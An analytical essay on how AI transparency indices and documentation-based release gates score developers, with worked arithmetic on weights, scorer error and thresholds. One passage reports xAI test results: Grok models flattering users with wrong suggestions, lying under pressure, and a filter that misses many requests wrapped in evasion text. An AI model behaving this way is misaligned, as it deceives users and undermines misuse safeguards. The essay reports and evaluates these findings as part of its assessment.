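Two members of the index team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 138 and settled those by discussion. Their agreement rate was 89.4%, compared with about 85% in the previous two editions.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31, so scorers awarded the point about 31% of the time. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on 57% of decisions (0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57). The real scorers' agreement was about three-quarters of the way from 57% to 100%. That is good for a task that requires this much judgement, though the true figure may be somewhat lower because some indicators were easy for nearly every company to pass or fail.

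The 138 disagreements average between ten and eleven per company. If each were equally likely to go in either direction, two reviewers working alone would typically differ by about three points on a company's total (the square root of 10.6). Discussion should make the final score more reliable than that. But the hospital company has one reviewer and only fifty items, worth two points each. At the same rate of disagreement, a second reviewer would differ on about five items, and the two totals would typically be four or five points apart, which is more than the three points by which the card passed.

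High agreement also does not show that the scorers had all the relevant information. Both read the same report, so if the searchers had missed a passage, both scorers would have awarded 0 and counted as agreeing. The comparison with the agent suggests that missing information matters at least as much as differences of judgement. The human searchers missed relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, although not all of it would have changed a score.

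The scorers' independence also matters. Wan and colleagues disclose that their Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and say the partnerships did not affect the scoring. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The centre publishes each answer with the reason for its score, so readers can check the scoring.

In the *Atlas* pipeline, three language models each label every subsection, and the pipeline uses the majority label. Scoring one model's documentation costs less than $0.06, so a company could rescore its documents after every edit.

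Voting among the three models removes some errors. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two of the three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But all three receive the same search results, and if the right passage is missing, all three are likely to return "absent". With three labels, the vote can also split three ways, and *AI Transparency Atlas* gives no rule for resolving such a split. It also doesn't report a comparison with human scorers, so the error rate of its scoring is unknown.

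### Weights, including the hidden ones

The *Atlas* scheme gives 25% of the total score to safety evaluation, 20% to critical risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and 15% each to training data and basic model details. The other four sections share the remaining 25%. *Atlas* argues that weighting exposes important gaps that an unweighted score would hide.

If the 36-line table is right, safety evaluation has the same 25% share of the score as it would if every line counted equally, because it has nine of the lines. The weights raise critical risk from 14% to 20% and training data from 8% to 15%, mostly by reducing the share for basic model details. Some of the weights within sections are hard to explain. The results of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, count for 1%, the same as the name of the model's developer.

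The index has no explicit weights, but every indicator is worth the same number of points, so topics with more indicators count for more. Wan and colleagues have 12 indicators on acquiring data and 5 on risks, so data acquisition counts for more than twice as much.

One fact can also earn points on several related indicators. IBM used its figure of 832,102 GPU-hours as the basis for its answer on training compute and as part of its answer on training time. Multiplying that figure by the power each GPU draws (0.7 kW) and an allowance for the rest of the data centre (1.3) gives 757 megawatt-hours of energy, which standard factors convert to 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.1 million litres of water. Each of these five answers earned a point, so one measurement helped IBM earn as many points as the index offers for all its risk indicators. A developer that kept its GPU-hours secret could lose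 all five points.

Which of two developers looks more transparent can depend on the weights. Suppose one publishes everything the schemes ask for about its training data and computing, the other publishes everything they ask for about risks, safety tests and mitigations, and neither publishes anything else.

| What the developer discloses | Points from Wan and colleagues | Points in *AI Transparency Atlas* |
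|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing | 29 | 20 |
| Risks, safety tests and mitigations | 15 | 49 |

The first developer scores nearly twice as high as the second in the index but less than half as high in the other scheme. Neither result is a mistake. The first developer's documentation is more useful to someone studying copyright, and the second's is more useful to someone worried about misuse. Whoever sets the weights decides which reader's needs count more towards the total.

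### What a reviewer can tell from the page

Both schemes mostly measure completeness, but a complete document can still be bad. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assess more than completeness in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They propose 242 checks for the training-content summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, and they applied the checks to the five summaries they could find by January 2026.

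They divide the quality of a summary into transparency and usefulness. Usefulness depends on whether readers can find the document and understand it. Transparency has four parts, which apply equally well to the error rate on the hospital model's card:

- **Completeness** means that the necessary information is there. The card gives an error rate.
- **Clarity** means that the information is unambiguous. The card explains what counts as an error, so that a reader knows whether a missing allergy and a misspelt name count the same.
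- **Consistency** means that terms, format and structure match within and across documents. The card defines an error the same way in the summary and in the table of results.
- **Correctness** means that the information is accurate and reliable. The model really does make errors at that rate.

A reviewer can judge the first three by reading the card. To judge correctness, the reviewer needs evidence beyond the card, such as the test data, the company's records or the model itself. Rating a card "detailed" does not show that it is correct, since an invented error rate with a sample size and a margin of error would look more detailed than an honest "about 5%".

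Readers of technical documents also care about correctness. Blankvoort and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of documentation and data quality, and five included correctness. In one of those studies, a survey of 88 experts, accuracy was among the most important qualities.

Comparing a developer's answers with each other can catch some errors, because if two answers can't both be true, at least one must be wrong. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. For IBM's model, with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, close to the 5.66 × 10^23 that IBM reported.

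IBM's answers about hardware are less consistent. In the report that Stanford CRFM published, IBM states that training used 768 GPUs and lasted 120 days. Running continuously, those GPUs would total about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than two and a half times the 832,102 that IBM gives. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as long pauses or stages that used fewer GPUs, but the report doesn't give one. The scorers awarded the points for both answers because each contains what its own criteria require.

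The mismatch came to light only because IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to check its claims. A company that published none of these figures would have scored 0 on those indicators, and nobody could have found an inconsistency in them. IBM earned its points for publishing the figures, and checking them was a separate task.

### When a higher score means more disclosure

The first premise is safest when one set of documents contains everything in another set plus additional information. If the hospital team adds the error rate on letters about children, its score rises from 78 to 80 and its readers know more. With different weights, the score would still rise, but by a different amount.

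The weight given to each point can change how two companies rank. In the index, Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, plus thirteen that OpenAI missed, so almost any reasonable weighting would put Anthropic ahead. Google finished two points above Amazon, with ten points that Amazon missed, while Amazon had eight that Google missed. Doubling the weight of three of those eight would put Amazon ahead.

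Scores from different metrics are even harder to compare, and xAI gets nearly opposite results under the two schemes. A score such as 78 means little without the name of the metric, its version and how the scorers found the documents. It is a count of the answers in those documents that met the designers' criteria, weighted as the designers chose.

A company that runs its own gate can score every team by the same fixed method. Even then, a card that scores 78 is only two items ahead of one that scores 74. The team with the lower score may have written more, but on subjects the checklist leaves out or in answers that fell just short of earning the points.

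## What a high score is evidence of

In December 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, had two very different transparency scores. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tying it for last place among the 13 companies in their index. *AI Transparency Atlas* put it at about 80%, level with the best providers. The second premise of the case for gates is that enough disclosure is good evidence of whatever the gate is meant to secure. Testing that premise requires knowing what a high score is evidence of, and xAI's two scores conflict even on whether the company disclosed much.

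### Why xAI's scores are 66 points apart

One possible explanation is that xAI improved. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3 on evidence they gathered mainly in May and June 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 came out in July with no system card. xAI then published a card for it in August and one for Grok 4.1 in November. *Atlas* reviewed the November card, and its 80% is an average for xAI as a provider.

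But the online dashboard of *AI Transparency Atlas* also covers Grok 3. Its eight section scores for that model, multiplied by the section weights, come to 75.5%. The choice of model therefore seems to account for only about 5 of the 66 points. On similar topics, the two schemes give Grok 3 almost opposite results:

| Topic | Wan and colleagues | *AI Transparency Atlas* dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 0 of 4 points | 90% |
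| Training data | 0 of 20 points | 60% |
| Risks and safety | 0 of 10 points | 100% for critical risks, 64% for safety evaluation |

The weights don't explain the gap either. *Atlas* gives 45% of its score to critical risks and safety evaluation, but xAI earned nothing on the index's ten indicators for a model's risks and the mitigations built into it. If Wan and colleagues had given those indicators 45% of the weight, xAI would have scored below 14.

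Most of the gap must come from what earns a point and where the scorers looked. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which gives the index's reasons item by item, shows how strict the standard was. xAI had announced that it trained Grok 3 on its own Colossus cluster with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. The scorers gave xAI a point for naming the owner of the computers but none for the amount of computing, because "ten times" is not a figure in usable units. xAI's website put the cluster at 200,000 GPUs, but the scorers gave no point for hardware because nothing showed that Grok 3 had used all of them.

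The scorers were equally strict on risk. xAI had published a draft framework that discussed cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it was meant only for future models, so the scorers gave xAI a 0 on whether it had listed Grok 3's risks. They also gave it a 0 on risk evaluation because they could find no test results.

The dashboard has a looser rule, which gives a model full points for a topic if information on it is present and none if it is absent. The *Atlas* paper describes a stricter system that marks down vague statements. Software that checked only whether xAI had published something about cyber risk could reasonably have counted the draft framework. This may be how Grok 3 got 100% for critical risks.

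The sources differed too. xAI did not write its own report for the index, which generally lowers a company's score, but even a 19-point gain, which AI21 Labs got by responding to its initial score, would have raised xAI's score only to 33. The dashboard has no date, so its searches may have picked up pages that xAI published after June 2025, or pages about later Grok models.

With a pass mark of 75, Grok 3 would pass a gate based on the dashboard by half a point and fail one based on the index by 61 points. To pass the index gate, xAI would have had to write about its training data and run or publish risk tests. Under the dashboard gate, it could have released the model even though Stanford's scorers could find no risk results for it.

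The date of scoring also matters. Grok 4 gets 93.5% by the same arithmetic on the dashboard, although it had no system card when it was released in July 2025. A gate has to score the documents that exist on the day of release, and most of the documentation behind that score may not have existed then.

Both of xAI's scores are now out of date. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, is about 40 pages long, compared with six for Grok 4.1's.

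### Five conclusions a reader might draw

If the scorers agree on a high score, a reader might draw any of five conclusions from it, and each depends on something the score does not measure.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The developer disclosed a lot | The metric asks for specifics, and the scorers found the right documents |
| The disclosures are true | The developer ran its tests properly and reported them honestly |
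| The developer was careful | Careful developers publish more than careless ones |
| Outsiders can check the claims | The developer released the data, code or access that a check requires |
| The system is safe | The tests covered the dangers that matter in use, and the results were good |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows how these can come apart within six pages. xAI measures how often its models comply with requests that break its safety policy, using several thousand prompts in six languages. While preparing this card, the company discovered that the results in its earlier cards came from the English prompts alone. Someone scoring those earlier cards for completeness would have seen a test and a result and awarded the points.

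It is hard to say whether this makes xAI a careful developer. Running the wrong test was a lapse, but finding and publishing the mistake was good practice, and neither affects how many topics the card covers. Scores also reflect how much effort a company puts into reporting, which some companies have more reason to do. In the index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information. A high score may therefore reflect a company's customer base as much as its engineering practices.

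Outsiders can check some of xAI's card. xAI tested honesty with MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions, so anyone with access to the model could try to repeat the test. They could not repeat the refusal test, because xAI keeps those prompts private. Withholding test materials is common. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and only IBM did so for risk tests. About eight of the index's 100 indicators concern things an outsider would need to repeat the developer's work, such as model weights, code and training data, so a company could miss all of them and still score about 92.

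Some of the disclosed results are also unflattering. Grok 4 gave in to a user's wrong suggestion in 7% of sycophancy tests, while the two versions of Grok 4.1 did so in 19% and 23%. The rate of lying under pressure rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% and 46% for the two newer versions. xAI writes that its training reduces both behaviours, which could still be true if the rates would have been higher without it. In xAI's tests, a filter meant to stop requests for dangerous biological knowledge missed 3% of plain requests, but 20% of requests that came with text designed to get around it.

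Publishing these results is useful because a customer who cares about sycophancy can see that the older model did better. But *Atlas* gives two points for reporting a sycophancy rate and four for reporting on deception, whether the rates go up or down. A gate based only on total points therefore doesn't take into account the results that help the customer.

### Epic's sepsis model

A developer can report a real test result that still misleads the people who rely on it. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, also supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect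 model 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

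According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the original model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The highest matches the top of Epic's range, so Epic's figure could have been correct. But it described the model's performance on certain patients, under a certain definition of sepsis, and a hospital that read it as a forecast of its own results could have been badly wrong.

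Epic's original figure would have earned points on a checklist that requires test results. The same problem could affect the hypothetical company's discharge-letter model. If its card gives an error rate of 2% from three city hospitals, that figure can be correct and still be weak evidence of how well the model would handle a rural clinic's letters.

Those results are for the first version of the model. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which it trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms. The study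 recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and hospitals would need to do this however much documentation Epic provided.

### Medical devices with little public documentation

Regulators have also approved many AI products that would fail a transparency gate. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to 2023. The review found detailed performance results for only 46.1% of the devices, the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data for 3.6%, and a link to a peer-reviewed publication for 1.9%.

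A 2024 study, *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, rated 14 AI products for healthcare, most of them for reading medical images, on a survey worth 55 points. The questions covered intended use, how the developer built the algorithm, ethics, testing and warnings about use. Scores ranged from 3.5 points (6.4%) to 33.5 (60.9%). All 14 developers specified their product's inputs and outputs. Seven summarised their method, five said where the training data came from, and only three explained how people had labelled it.

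A pass mark of 75% would have kept all 14 products off the market. It is unclear whether that would have protected patients, because the study measured disclosure, not accuracy. The lowest-scoring products were also the ones without scientific publications, so the score partly measures whether a company publishes papers.

The FDA may also have seen evidence that is missing from the public record, because manufacturers give it material that it does not publish. A device may therefore have gone through serious testing that the 692-device review could not count. Even so, a doctor choosing between two devices cannot use the public record to tell a well-tested one from a poorly tested one. Low scores here are good evidence of a problem with public information but weak evidence that any particular device is unsafe.

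### When a careful developer stays silent

Security gives developers a reason to withhold information. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One of the eight commitments was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

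The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence, which could be because the company did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. As Wang and colleagues point out, the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it. One indicator asks about programmes for detecting insider threats, and a company that runs a good one has reason not to publish details its own staff could read. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

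Security is a better reason for leaving out details than for saying nothing. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their models. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures, and argue that providing the level of detail they ask for reduces security little or not at all. Google and Anthropic were both among the eight, although they cite security when they decline to answer other questions. A developer can state that it restricts access to weights and logs every copy without publishing who has access.

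A change in score may reveal little about security. Wang and colleagues gave IBM zero for protecting model weights, and IBM then earned the theft-prevention point in the 2025 index, for which Wan and colleagues assessed Granite 3.3. IBM's disclosure had changed, but anyone can download Granite 3.3's weights, so preventing theft could do little to protect them.

Companies withhold information for other reasons too. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google worried that details of its training data could help someone poison it, and that figures on computing could help competitors copy its methods. Copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to say less about where its data came from. Some of these reasons serve the company more than the public, but none implies that its safety work is poor.

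A release gate that treats every missing answer as a missing safeguard will hold back some well-protected models. To avoid this, the gate could let developers show sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as the European documentation form allows. It would then no longer measure public transparency, but that may be acceptable if its purpose is safety.

### What true disclosures leave out

A complete and accurate list of facts may still omit the decisions behind them. Orr (2026) makes this argument about training-data laws in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Since January 2026, a California law separate from SB 53 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve categories. The EU also requires a public summary.

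Orr first complains that the early summaries are vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. A novelist who reads it can't tell whether OpenAI used her books. xAI's summary of the data in its Grok 4.1 card is similarly broad. The company has also challenged the California law in court, arguing that it would force xAI to reveal trade secrets. A stricter metric could address the vagueness by giving no points for general answers.

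Orr's second complaint, which is harder to fix, is that a list of a dataset's contents does not explain how or why the developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers prioritise pages. According to research that Orr cites, this prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers usually write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy sequence of steps, although the real work involved many improvised choices that someone could have challenged.

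Suppose the company states on its card that it trained its model on 200,000 discharge letters from three hospitals. This is true, and it earns the points for data source and data size. The team had also removed every letter longer than four pages, because long letters slowed down training. Most of those letters were about patients with several chronic illnesses, for whom a bad summary is most dangerous. The company could address all fifty checklist items without mentioning any of this.

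The company could add an item asking why it chose the data it did. That would help if the team remembered the four-page rule and thought it important, but the answer would still be the team's own account, written afterward. A log that engineers keep while they work would be better evidence than a longer card. Orr argues from reasoning and examples and does not measure how often such omissions lead to harm, so the argument shows that a complete disclosure can miss something important, but not how common this is.

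### How much a pass should change the odds

A score can be useful evidence without being proof. How useful it is depends on how much more often sound systems pass than unsound ones. The figures in the following example are invented.

Out of 100 systems, 70 are sound and 30 are not. Suppose that 90% of the sound systems pass the transparency gate, along with 60% of the unsound ones:

- 63 sound systems pass (90% of 70).
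- 18 unsound systems pass (60% of 30).
- Of the 81 that pass, 63 are sound, which is about 78%.

A user who picks one of the released systems at random has a 78% chance of getting a sound one, up from 70% without the gate. More than one in five of the released systems are still unsound, and the gate has also held back seven sound ones.

Now suppose that unsound systems pass just as often as sound ones, at 90%. Then 63 of the 70 sound systems and 27 of the 30 unsound ones pass. Sound systems make up 70% of those that pass, the same share as before the test, so a pass is no evidence that a system is sound. This would happen if, for example, every team hired the same good technical writer.

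The general rule is easier to see with odds:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (share of sound systems that pass ÷ share of unsound systems that pass)

In the first case, the odds start at 70 to 30 and the ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so a pass raises the odds to 3.5 to 1, which is the same 78%. In the second case, the ratio is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds.

Under the same rule, a pass would mean a 95% chance of soundness, or odds of 19 to 1, only if sound systems passed just over 8 times as often as unsound ones. If 90% of sound systems passed, no more than 11% of unsound ones could. A completeness score is unlikely to separate them that well, because a team with an unsound system can usually still describe its data, intended uses and test results.

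### Whether scores predict safety

For a real metric, someone would have to measure those two pass rates. Neither Wan and colleagues nor *AI Transparency Atlas* compares scores with incidents, safety or accuracy, so their results can't provide the rates. Catapang's proposed test would produce figures of this kind, but it has no results yet.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published safety grades for AI companies. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek got some of the worst. xAI's poor grade fits the 14 from Wan and colleagues much better than the 80% from *Atlas*, but one company is far too small a sample to test a metric. The institute's graders also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company would tend to do badly both in their grades and in a transparency index.

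A proper test of whether transparency correlates with safety would need more companies and an outcome that does not depend on their own documents, such as error rates measured by outsiders. With 13 companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Scoring individual models would give a larger sample, but models from the same company share many practices, so they would not be fully independent.

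Counting publicly reported incidents would be easier, but it could give the wrong answer. Popular products have more incidents because more people use them, and more open companies report more of what goes wrong. For example, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal tests covered only English. A count of known faults would make xAI look worse than a company that had made the same mistake and not disclosed it.

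## Where to set the threshold

The third premise in the case for gates is that some number separates enough disclosure from too little. The 2025 results of the Stanford index are a good place to test this. Suppose a large buyer accepted models only from companies that reached a set score. With the scores from Wan and colleagues, three round numbers would give these results:

| Company | Score | Line at 40 | Line at 50 | Line at 60 |
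|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Writer | 72 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Anthropic | 46 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Google | 41 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Amazon | 39 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| OpenAI | 35 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Meta | 31 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Alibaba | 26 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mistral | 18 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
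| Midjourney | 14 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| xAI | 14 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the average it reports. Neither difference would change the table.)

Thresholds of 50 and 60 give identical results because no company scored between 47 and 65. At 75, the hospital company's pass mark, only IBM would pass. A threshold in the wide gap below AI21 Labs would cause few arguments, but the gap reflects the scores of 13 companies in one year, not how much disclosure a buyer needs. A single new company with a score of 55 would split it.

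### What could justify one line over another

Some thresholds do rest on a fact outside the score. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate for a conversational marketing assistant. The gate requires 95% of answers to arrive within 15 seconds. The 15-second limit came from staff who tried the system before the study and gave up when answers took longer. The gate also requires the assistant to succeed at 80% of its tasks, but Maiorano based that number on the system's usual success rate of 92–95%, setting it low enough to ignore ordinary variation. Such a threshold can detect that something has broken, but it can't show that 80% is good enough for users.

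A transparency score could have a threshold similar to the 15-second rule. Researchers could give doctors model cards with different scores and test whether the doctors can tell which letters the model handles badly. If most doctors could do so with cards above 70 and few could with cards below it, that would be a reason to set the threshold at 70. Neither the Stanford index nor *AI Transparency Atlas* includes such a test.

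A safety-minded buyer might care whether a company tested its model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model. Only four of the 13 companies in the index did both: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. A threshold of 50 or 60 would exclude Anthropic and OpenAI but admit Writer, which is not one of the four. A threshold of 40 would admit Anthropic, but also Google, which is not one of them either. To admit all four, the buyer would have to lower the threshold to 35, which would also admit Amazon, Google and Writer. Because no threshold on the total score separates the four from the rest, a buyer who wants risk results should ask for them directly.

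Pass rates can't settle where to set the threshold either, although they are useful for planning. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (2026) reports on a release gate for 157 add-on skills for AI agents. Each skill gets a score for how thoroughly its test suite covers what the skill is meant to do. A score of 80% is mandatory and 90% is recommended. At first assessment, 57 skills fell short of 80% and 76 fell short of 90%, so making the recommended level mandatory would have sent 19 more skills back for work. The pass rates don't show whether those 19 skills were inadequately tested.

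### The error in a single score

Even a well-chosen line has to cope with imprecise scoring. The index's paired scorers disagreed on 10.6% of the indicators, and a simple model turns that rate into an error band for one person scoring alone:

1. Assume that every indicator has a right answer, that both scorers get it wrong equally often, and that their mistakes are independent. Call the error rate e.
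2. The scorers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.106 gives e ≈ 0.056, so each scorer errs on about 5.6% of indicators.
3. If mistakes on different indicators are also independent, the variance of a total out of 100 is 100 × 0.056 × 0.944 ≈ 5.3. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 2.3 points.
4. About 95% of totals fall within 1.96 standard deviations of their average, which is 4.5 points either way.

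With a threshold of 40, both Google, which passed by one point, and Amazon, which failed by one, fall within this 4.5-point band. With a threshold of 50, Anthropic falls within it, four points short. Only the threshold of 60 has no company within 4.5 points of it.

On the hospital company's shorter checklist, the same error rate gives a standard deviation of about 3.3 points and a band of 6.4 points either way.

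Two scorers who misread an unclear criterion in the same way will agree, so their disagreements understate the error. A scorer who is strict about vague answers will be strict on many indicators at once, so the mistakes will add up instead of cancelling out, and the true band will be wider. The model assumes that mistakes in both directions are equally likely, which can't be quite right, because a company that deserved 95 would have 95 chances to lose a point and only five to gain one, and would average about 90.

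Joint scoring should narrow the band. Once two scorers have discussed their disagreements, a mistake remains only if both made it (about 0.3% of indicators) or if they settled on the wrong answer. If they resolve four out of five disagreements correctly, the error rate falls to about 2.4% and the band to three points either way. If discussion were no better than tossing a coin, the band would stay at 4.5 points. Google and Amazon are both still within three points of a threshold of 40, so a buyer who accepted one and rejected the other would be relying on a difference that could be due to scoring error.

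### When strong sections make up for silence

Most transparency metrics use compensatory scoring, in which points for one item can make up for a gap on another. *AI Transparency Atlas*, for example, gives 5 points to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 5 to cyber risk, 4 to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and 4 to deceptive behaviour. A developer could say nothing about these four topics and still score 82 by covering everything else in full. It could leave out the whole safety evaluation section, worth 25 points, and still score 75.

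Giving these topics still more weight would not help much. When the score is a sum of points, one missing item can make a document fail by itself only if it is worth more than the difference between the threshold and 100. With a threshold of 75, the item would have to be worth more than 25 points, and a 100-point scale can have at most three such items.

#### Taking the lowest section

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by counting only the weakest section. Its rubric, written at Google, has 28 tests of whether a machine-learning system is ready for real use, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, or a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A system with section totals of 7, 7, 7 and 1 has 22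 of the 28 points, or 79%, but its final score is 1. According to the rubric, a system at that level may have "serious holes in reliability".

Breck and colleagues chose the lowest section score as the overall score because they thought all four sections were important. They concede that an engineer's work may have no effect, since the score rises only when the weakest section improves.

In the *Atlas* example, the developer that skipped the four topics has 10 of the 20 points for critical risks (50%), 17 of the 25 for safety evaluation (68%), and full marks elsewhere. Its lowest section score is 50%, so it fails a threshold that requires 75% in every section.

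The minimum rule is much harsher when there are many small sections. Wan and colleagues break down the index's results by 15 main topics. IBM's lowest topic score is 75% and Writer's is 40%. The other 11 companies each scored 0% on at least one topic, including AI21 Labs, which scored 66 overall but earned no points for disclosing the properties of its training data. A buyer who used the lowest topic score would reject all 11 at any threshold above 0%. Small sections also magnify scoring errors. IBM's 75% is three out of four indicators on capabilities, and one more zero would have cut it to 50%. The rule works better with a few large sections, like the four that Breck and colleagues use.

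#### Blocking on a single failure

A hard block is a single failure that stops release regardless of the total score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) includes hard blocks in a readiness score for AI agents. The score combines the agents' behaviour in tests, the quality of their instructions and tools, compliance evidence and governance. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the score, but readers can judge the arithmetic without trusting the product.

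The index combines its parts with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so a low score on one part lowers the result further. The silent developer would still pass on this measure. If each *Atlas* section counts according to its weight, the geometric mean is 100 × 0.50^0.20 × 0.68^0.25 ≈ 79, down from 82. The index's hard block would stop the release. If an agent has a critical safety failure, a prohibited use or missing mandatory compliance evidence, Bousetouane caps its score just below the level that would allow release. With a threshold of 75 and a margin of one point, the silent developer would score 74, as would a developer that had earned 99 before the cap.

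*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) has a similar rule for applications built on language models. It calculates a weighted score from measures such as cost, speed and faithfulness to sources, but a version that violates policy cannot pass, whatever its score.

Each blocking item added to the list raises the chance that a complete document will be wrongly blocked. If a scorer misjudges each item 5.6% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a complete document has a 21% chance of failing at least one of four blocking items, and a 44% chance with ten. A company should therefore keep the list short and have a second person check every block.

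#### Holding the doubtful cases

Other gates have a middle outcome. Maiorano's gate releases a new version only if it meets the target on all five of its measures. It rejects the version if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and holds anything in between for engineers to examine. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Its four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. The last is for cases with no results at all, and the gate's rules never allow missing evidence to lead to promotion.

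A hold band catches different documents depending on whether the company applies it to the overall score or to each section. A band of 4.5 points on either side of 75 runs from 70.5 to 79.5, so the silent developer's overall score of 82 clears it. If the company applied Maiorano's rule to each section with a target of 75%, it would reject any document with a section below 52.5%, including this one, which scored 50% for critical risks. Had the developer covered those risks, its 68% for safety evaluation would have put the document on hold. Under Zeloni and colleagues' principle, silence on four topics would at least send the document to a human reviewer.

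| Rule, with a line at 75 | Result for the silent developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 82 | Pass |
| Weighted geometric mean of sections | 79 | Pass |
| Hold band around the total | 82, above the band | Pass |
| Lowest section | 50 | Fail |
| Hard block on any of the four topics | Capped at 74 | Fail |
| Maiorano's rule on each section | Critical risks below 52.5% | Fail |

In Maiorano's 38 test runs, the gate flagged two builds for rejection, and both would have passed without the measure of how often the assistant cited its sources. This shows that the measure was worth including, but two bad builds are too few to show whether the threshold should be 80%, 70% or 90%.

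Of these remedies, a short list of hard blocks seems best for a transparency gate, because the company has to say which facts it considers indispensable and a team that fails can see exactly what to add. The lowest-section rule, by contrast, protects whole topics, including their unimportant parts. A hold band is also worth having because it addresses a different problem, measurement error near the threshold.

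### When the scale changes

A company that set a threshold in 2024 would have had to reconsider it a year later. The index's average fell from 58 to 40.7 between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) treats this as a real decline, though it also notes that the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine were the same.

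The average fell for several reasons. Four of the 13 companies were not in the 2024 edition, and they averaged 21.5. The average for eight of the nine returning companies fell about six points, from 52.9 in 2024 to 47.1 in 2025, while the average for the whole index fell 17. The ninth company, AI21 Labs, also scored lower. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies were also assessed on very different models. Mistral's, for example, had downloadable weights in 2024 but not in 2025.

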